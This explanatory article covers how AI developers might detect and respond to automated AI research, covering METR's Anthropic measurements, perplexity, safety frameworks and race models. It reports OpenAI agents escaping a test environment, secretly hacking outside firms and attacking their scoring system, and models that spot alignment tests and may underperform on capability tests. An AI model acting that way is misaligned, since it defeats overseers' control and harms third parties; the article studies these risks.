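# What AI developers should do when a dangerous capability first appears, and how their responses can start a race

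## The choice a capability milestone puts to developers

A capability milestone is the point at which an artificial intelligence (AI) system first gains an ability that could cause large-scale harm or sharply speed up AI progress. The system's developers are usually the first to notice, either during testing or in their own daily work, and they have to choose a response while other companies work towards the same capability. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett ask what developers should do when their tests reveal a sufficiently dangerous capability.

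In April 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic could keep Mythos from the public, but that would not stop the same ability from appearing in other developers' models. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, 80,000 Hours expected a Chinese model to match Mythos within months.

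Developers can act at several stages of a model's life. Training adjusts a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to improve its outputs. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and other data. Release means giving customers or the public access to the model. Internal deployment means using the model for the company's own work, whether or not the public has it. A company can therefore hold a model back from the public while its engineers use it to build the next one.

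### AGI and the automation of AI research

People often take the decisive milestone to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as good as skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Others mean a narrower system that can do the work of an AI laboratory, which includes writing code and designing, running and interpreting experiments. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project distinguish between the two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls a system that fully automates AI research a "Superhuman AI Researcher" and uses a separate name for one that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

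The ability to automate AI research may well come before AGI, because AI research is mostly software work and models are already strong at software. If it does, there will be less time for safety testing and legislation before AGI arrives. Suppose that AGI is a year of research away from the first automated researcher, at the pace of human teams. If the automated researcher makes the work go four times as fast, the year shrinks to three months. A safety test that needs people to watch a model for six weeks would still take six weeks. Legislatures would not speed up either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Congress can take several years to act.

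The same arithmetic applies to the leading developer's lead over its nearest competitor. A company three months ahead, and the only one with the automated researcher, could make progress in those three months that would otherwise take a year, so the reward for being first is greatest at the milestone that most needs caution.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces its more capable successors, comes in degrees, so AI research is unlikely to become automated on a single day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a range from routine jobs that companies have given to models for years, such as writing code to filter data, to models that build their successors with no human involvement or understanding. He wrote in November 2026 that AI could not yet do the latter but might be able to soon.

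Companies have moved well along that range. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios. In September Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) put Anthropic's pace of development at twice the previous year's.

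The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the share of research it does, since somebody still has to choose the experiments and interpret the results. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that the evidence supports rapid progress towards full automation, but find it less clear how much this will accelerate capabilities. The fourfold speed-up above is only an illustration. People disagree about the true figure, which the evaluation group METR has tried to measure.

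### Five responses

A team that has reached a milestone can publish, withhold, slow down or stop, coordinate with others, or press on.

Publishing can mean describing the method, reporting the test results or putting the model's weights online for anyone to download. The argument for publishing is that whoever would otherwise hold the technology can't be trusted with it. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that the most advanced AI should reach everyone openly and cheaply, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it (Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). But publication can't be undone, so if the model turns out to be dangerous, its developer cannot recall the copies.

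Withholding means keeping the model, or the knowledge of what it can do, inside the company. Anthropic did this early in its history. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei recalled that Anthropic arguably could have launched first, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It released later, partly because its leaders were unsure they wanted to start a race, and he thinks the delay had real commercial consequences. The race started anyway, so Anthropic's restraint changed which company started it and perhaps slightly changed when it began.

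A developer can also slow its work or stop it. OpenAI paused model training in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies. Anthropic later delayed a pretraining run by six weeks while its other research went on. Amodei favours pacing, which means deliberately limiting the rate of capability progress, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now that researchers have the models of 2026 to study. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports a similar concern from Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who said that no company has solved alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what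 its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Developers can share the disadvantages of restraint by coordinating. Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. In July 2026, employees of the American AI companies wrote a letter asking for a broader international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. More than 1,300 had signed it by the time of Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* The employees conceded that competitive pressure stops any one company from slowing down alone. An agreement could relieve that pressure if each party can tell whether the others are keeping to it.

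The remaining option is to continue development, which its defenders justify in two ways. Liu wrote that if he slacked off or delayed training a model, other companies' models would develop all the same. Amodei argues that a leading company can show that careful practices are possible, and that rivals then copy them to win recruits and customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top". These reasons are in tension, because a developer with enough influence to raise its rivals' standards probably has enough to speed them up as well. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to the front to set an example induces others to race too, which is a bad trade if the example falls short of what safety needs.

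### Who decides

Liu writes as one employee among many, with no power over what his company does, but individuals sometimes have more influence. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX all said in September 2026 that AI development needed to slow, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a dire public warning. The resignation brought the subject to a wider public, though the order of events does not prove that it influenced the three men.

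Company leaders directly control the computing budget, the start of a training run and the release date, so in theory they could slow down whenever they liked. But they answer to investors, and in September both Anthropic and OpenAI were heading towards very large stock market offerings, although OpenAI had postponed its own until after 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the decision to company leaders at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the head of the company that is winning should set the pace for everyone.

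Governments can overrule both. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order took both models offline. According to the weekly newsletter issue *AI #173*, the administration acted on a report that someone had found a way around one model's safeguards, and Amodei had told officials that he saw no need for a shutdown.

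Amodei himself wants governments to have a power of this kind, with a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary use. It would cover the training, internal use and release of frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time). But a government with the power to stop a model may not be cautious about AI in general. The administration that forced two models offline in June rejected a slowdown in September, when President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, contrasts this remark with Amodei's position.

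### One pause, two companies

Whoever decides, the result depends on what other developers do next. In a hypothetical case, company A is 12 weeks ahead of company B. A finds that its new system can do most of the research that went into making it, and A's leaders stop work for eight weeks to study the system before using it to develop the next one.

If B carries on exactly as before, A still has a four-week lead when it resumes work. The pause has shortened A's lead, though that may be worth accepting. But B's leaders hear of the pause and realize that the capability is within reach and that they could take the lead. They cut the safety tests on B's next model from the planned eight weeks to two. The six weeks saved put B two weeks ahead by the time A resumes.

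A's leaders now feel that their caution has hurt them. To catch up, they cancel their remaining tests and hand the research to the system they had paused to examine. Both companies end up testing less than they would have if A had never paused.

None of this requires anyone to be reckless. B's leaders may sincerely think that they are the safer developer, or suspect that A kept working in secret. Small changes to the scenario would also change the outcome. If B had matched the pause, A would have kept its 12-week lead and both would have gained eight weeks for study. The length of the lead matters a great deal too. If A had been 30 weeks ahead, B could have skipped every test and still been well behind, so A would have had no reason to hurry.

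### The leads in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of other AI companies. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judged in September that these two dominate progress and that the others would struggle to catch up, and Karpf ranked Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. These rankings don't show how many months separate the companies, but Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as starting at his own company and at others across the industry. That makes it unlikely that one American company will reach automated research long before its closest rival, so the invented A, with its 12 weeks, may not be far from the real situation.

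There are better figures for the gap between the United States and China. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months, based on dozens of tests, and quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as saying six to nine months. Epoch measures from public release, so its figure understates the gap if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) adds about two months for this delay, which would make the true gap roughly nine months.

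The gap would be wider if Chinese developers could not learn from American ones. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as their Chinese counterparts. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this advantage alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, shortens that lead by about six and a half months, leaving a gap close to the one that Epoch and others observe. The evidence for the distillation figure is thin, and ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following is larger, since a follower can also copy proven methods and buy training data more cheaply a few months later.

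In the story of A and B, B's progress was entirely its own. But if half of a follower's speed comes from the leader, the follower also slows down when the leader does, so a pause shortens the lead by less than the length of the pause.

The average American lead across many tests can be a poor guide to the lead on any particular milestone. Kumari cites data in which Chinese models handle about 75% of a set of engineering tasks at a fifth of the cost, while American models keep their advantage on the most complex ones. But ChinaTalk finds China closest to the United States in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software on its own. This skill contributes most directly to automated AI research, so the lead may be shortest in the area where developers would most want a long one.

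Amodei treats the lead over China as the limit on how far democracies can slow down by themselves, because if they slowed further, Chinese projects that have not slowed would pull ahead. This limit does not settle how much of the lead a country can give up. Qian put that question to people in Washington who wanted the United States further ahead before it slowed, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026) that none of them seemed to have a clear answer. Qian worries that without one, the case for getting further ahead first will remain an argument against regulating the speed of AI at all.

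## How a developer can tell that the milestone has been reached

A company that plans to slow down at a capability milestone needs to know when it has reached one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, argued in 2017 that nobody would get a clear signal. His essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, draws on a 1960s psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Three quarters of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, compared with one in ten of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

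All the students could see the smoke, but Yudkowsky thought they were afraid of looking foolish if they reacted. A fire alarm lets people leave without embarrassment, because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too. He expected no event before AGI to do the same, partly because even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how near it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903.

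Events in 2026 support about half of this. Many insiders spoke up. Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for slower development in September, and in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. It is no longer embarrassing to say that a line is near, but no single observation has brought everyone to agree. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, were among those who rejected the call to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

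### Thresholds in the companies' own frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework based on capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which a developer must have specified safeguards in place before continuing. All three frameworks include thresholds for automated AI research but define them differently.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines two levels of capability. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then have strong security controls, chiefly against theft of the weights. A model reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. This is shown either by an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or by progress equal to a full model generation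 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches the lower level when developers have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates; an earlier version gave doubling the rate as the example. It reaches the higher level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Both levels call for tighter security around the model's weights, and for a review of the safety case before release or large-scale internal use.

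Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its threshold at "dramatic acceleration". The 2025 version defined this as one year of progress equal to two average years from the period 2018 to 2024. Crossing it required stronger security and a written case that the company had the risks from misaligned models under control. Anthropic now also publishes regular risk reports with a section on automated research. (Some frameworks let a company relax its requirements if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones.)

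Some of these definitions concern what a model can do, and others concern how much research has sped up since people began using it. The speed-up is easier to measure, but only after it has happened. By the time OpenAI has observed a fivefold speed-up for three months, it has made as much progress as it would have made in fifteen months at the 2024 rate. A definition based on ability could give earlier warning, but no standard test settles whether an agent matches a research team, so someone has to judge.

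Anthropic's threshold has had the most public test. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic relied on a staff survey whose sample size and wording made it weak evidence, and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor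 of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold itself. A threshold of two is of limited use when the best estimate is 1.97 and nobody can be sure of even the first decimal place.

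### Measuring the speed of research inside Anthropic

Cotra relied on the most thorough attempt so far to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, for which METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs and took no payment except free use of the models. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on computing power, headcount, code and the test scores of unreleased models.

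METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The project's staff disagreed, but most settled on a doubling.

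The public part of the argument rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into one score, so researchers can plot older and newer models on a single line and measure its slope. Since October 2025 the line has risen 1.9 times as steeply as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic has thus made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

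This result depends partly on unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Without the newest data, the company's own estimate had been 1.7. Mowshowitz points out that someone with data on only the public models could reasonably see a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. A contributor to the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a smaller acceleration, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data quite well.

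Other choices in the analysis move the figure between 1.1 and 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts METR raised about its own work. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. But further automation could speed up the work beyond METR's estimate.

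The share of the acceleration that comes from AI is even harder to estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading of the 80% figure, a company now moving at twice its old speed would be moving at 1.2 times its old speed without AI.

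In informal polls, employees gave much higher estimates, saying they were around 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and even if programmers work 12 times as fast, the company does not, because they still have to wait for experiments to finish.

The amount of code gives a rough check. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. For example, if output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code when everything else is unchanged, eight times the code doubles output. The argument holds only if the new code is as good and as concise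 as the old, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

The report's main weakness is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details would show others how to go faster. He also promised a report on where the company stands in relation to its own policy.

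METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress over the next 12 months, although its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and does not yet replace them. METR's findings are therefore consistent with saying that automation is well under way, and also with saying that the milestone of an automated researcher has not yet been reached.

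### What test scores can miss

Frameworks and indices both depend heavily on tests, which can overstate or understate what a model can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they overstate it. Benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real research is messier. Naam relies on internal figures from OpenAI and Google for the length of task that AI can complete in real work. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. An earlier result listed in METR's *Notes* supports Naam's general point. The people who maintain software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known coding test.

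Whether a developer finds an acceleration can also depend on the test it chooses. In April 2026 Epoch AI checked four measures of capability for an acceleration and found it in three. The fourth gives a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions.

A test can also make a model look safer or weaker than it is. In November 2026 three researchers writing in METR's notes compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait. A model that recognises an alignment test can behave well during it, and one that recognises a test of dangerous ability could deliberately do badly. The developer would then record a score below the threshold and go on without the safeguards that the threshold requires.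 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes both trends.

### Perplexity

Pachocki favours a measure that does not depend on any particular task. During pretraining a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that its developers kept out of the training data. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

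log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.04, so the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

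OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models on a sample of its own code. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures, assuming it used natural logarithms, as is usual. The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
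| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The differences in perplexity look small compared with the changes in what the models could do. Pachocki's explanation is that small gains in prediction bring new abilities, although he admits that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which value. He also doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Yudkowsky made the same point about the published graph. A developer can use perplexity to tell that its model has moved beyond the range of earlier models, but not to tell which abilities it will find there. Pachocki thinks this is enough to act on, and proposes that developers agree on common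 limits based partly on perplexity.

Log-perplexity has been falling much faster recently. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

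The steep fall is weaker evidence of self-improving AI than it looks. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong contributor gives a similar account, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from the delayed research and the unused computing power at the same time. If so, the slope should flatten once OpenAI has caught up. A slope that stayed steep through 2027 would be better evidence of automation.

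In a post on OpenAI's proposal, Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that it held back only a small amount of data for the test. A change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may also have distorted the comparison between older and newer models.

Pachocki acknowledges several flaws in this measure. Companies use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their figures are not directly comparable. Microsoft, whose model scored 0.819, could make a fair comparison only because OpenAI let it use the same test set and it already divided text in the same way. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, because part of any text is unpredictable. Near that limit, a tiny improvement in perplexity might accompany a large gain in ability.

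The most serious flaw is that perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Reasoning step by step makes models far more capable but does not lower their perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had about the same perplexity. OpenAI's models gained most of their new abilities in those years from reasoning and later training, so a company watching only perplexity would have concluded that little was happening.

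The discrepancy now runs the other way, since perplexity has broken its trend while two broad indices of capability have not. As a possible explanation, METR researchers suggested in December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is still only a hypothesis. A developer that wants a trigger for slowing down would do better to watch both perplexity and tested abilities, and to investigate further if either moves sharply.

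### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026, an accident changed more minds than any of these measurements did. OpenAI disclosed in July that its escaped agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been hacking through other systems for two months without anyone noticing. They also got into a cluster of computers inside OpenAI. They coordinated their plans and tried to keep them secret. OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

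Amodei called for a slowdown for two reasons, the incident and AI's growing role in building its successors. The agents' conduct alarmed him more than the damage, which was slight. *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), Qubit's summary of his essay, says that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, that some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and that they tried to break into the system that scored their performance. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

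Others responded quickly to Amodei's essay. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed its direction. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes Altman saying that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. OpenAI's summer pause had lasted just over two weeks, and the company reportedly kept its largest planned training run on hold while it added safeguards.

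Unlike a graph, an incident reaches everyone at about the same time, and each company knows that the others have heard of it. But an incident is a poor trigger to plan around, because it may come too late, and a dangerous model may never cause a visible one. The OpenAI incident showed that the company had lost control of capable agents, but it did not show that AI could run a research laboratory. The facts are also incomplete, because OpenAI limited METR's investigation to one week of the two months and gave the investigators only a few days in its offices.

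### When developers disagree about the date

Suppose that A and B, the two companies in the earlier example, have both promised to stop for eight weeks once AI doubles the speed of their research. A's staff estimate that AI has multiplied their speed by 2.1, so A stops. B's staff use different but equally sensible benchmarks, get 1.8 and continue. Neither company has broken its promise, but the pause cuts A's lead from 12 weeks to four. If B's estimate passes two a few months later and B also stops, A regains the eight weeks. But while A is waiting, it can't know whether B will keep its promise, or whether B's staff interpreted the data honestly or chose an interpretation that let them continue.

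A gap that large can arise without dishonesty. METR's own estimates for Anthropic alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR had far better access to the company than any rival will have. But companies have an incentive to date the milestone late, because a company that dates it early stops alone while the others keep working. Honest uncertainty will therefore tend to produce late dates. When an estimate is as close to the threshold as Anthropic's was in August, the choice of words is enough to determine whether the milestone counts as reached.

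Sharing the evidence would help rivals agree on a date, but it can also show them how to go faster. McCandlish decided that the risk outweighed the benefit. Pachocki, however, published OpenAI's perplexity figures because he judged that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify giving competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. The figures don't reveal OpenAI's methods, so they are easier to share than most of what METR saw at Anthropic. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic to publish its own figures, though he suspects that securities law would prevent this before December 14, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends.

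## Why competition lowers safety: the race models

In the story of A and B, both companies meant to be careful but tested less than they had planned. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how far this kind of decline in safety goes before it stops. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, and later researchers have tested it by changing its assumptions.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every team.

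Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

### How much safety a lead can buy

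Suppose that A and B know each other's capabilities and that A is ahead by D. If A chooses safety s and B lets it win, B can expect (1 − e)s. To overtake, B has to make up the whole of D by cutting precautions, so its own safety must be just below s − D. Winning is then worth about s − D to B, and B overtakes if

s − D > (1 − e)s

which is the same as s > D/e. A stays in front only if it gives B no reason to overtake, so the most safety it can afford is

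s = D/e (or 1, if D is larger than e)

Armstrong and colleagues write ∆ for the lead and reach the same formula.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, A's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. B's expected payoff is 0.1 whether it waits or overtakes. If A doubled its safety to 0.4, B could win with a safety of nearly 0.3 and expect a payoff of about the same, more than the 0.2 it would get by waiting. A lead of 0.3 lets A raise its safety to 0.6, which halves the chance of disaster to 40%. With a lead of 0.5, A can take every precaution.

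A wins in all of these cases, so the competition does not change who builds the AI. If both teams had taken every precaution, A would still have won, and the teams could have expected 1 and 0.5 instead of 0.2 and 0.1. They lose four fifths of that value because B could overtake A, although it never does. A can't avoid this loss by being careful on its own, because B would then overtake it.

### What the teams know about each other

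To see how knowledge affects the risk, Armstrong and colleagues let each team's capability fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners. They then solve the race among n teams for three states of knowledge. In each case safety can't exceed 1.

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses s = µ/(en).
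- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1).
- If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety is D/e, where D is its lead over the second team.

The probabilities of disaster below are calculated from their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
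| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A race is safest when the teams don't know where they stand, because a team then can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only endanger a victory it would have had anyway.

The other two columns differ because different teams take the risks. When capabilities are private, only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, even two very able teams will both cut their precautions if their capabilities are close. As µ grows, races with only weak teams become rare faster than close races do, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually more dangerous than private knowledge.

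The third row of the table is an exception. Skill matters less in that row and enmity is moderate, so many teams would take risks if they knew only their own capability. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leader can be completely safe in the quarter of races where the gap is above 0.5.

Whenever there is a risk, lower enmity reduces it. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

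The results so far assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a higher score only makes a team more likely to win. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead in score improves a team's chances. A team that is 0.1 ahead wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 5 and more than 99% of the time when it is 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, the result approaches the earlier formula, D/e.

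Luck makes most races safer, because cutting a precaution no longer guarantees a win. It can also make public knowledge safer than private knowledge. In one simulation, public knowledge is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, two teams that know they are level gain little from a small cut in precautions and quickly become careful, while a weak team that can't see its rivals still takes the risk of cutting them.

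Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles, while the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented much of the build-up. In the space race the two sides really were close, and the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 made the United States hurry. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence for it.

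AI companies know something about each other's progress, though less than the public-knowledge case assumes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures, it moved the race a little closer to the public-knowledge case. On Emery-Xu's account, such disclosure is more likely to help while luck still matters a great deal than near the end, when a small lead may decide the outcome. Automated research could make small leads matter more, if it lets whoever is slightly ahead pull away.

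### When teams can wait

Teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety once, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that decide in every period whether to use a new technology or wait until they understand it better. Each state's knowledge grows by chance through three levels, so the state that is behind can catch up. A state can use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker version that it understands better. Using the more powerful version makes the state more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without that danger.

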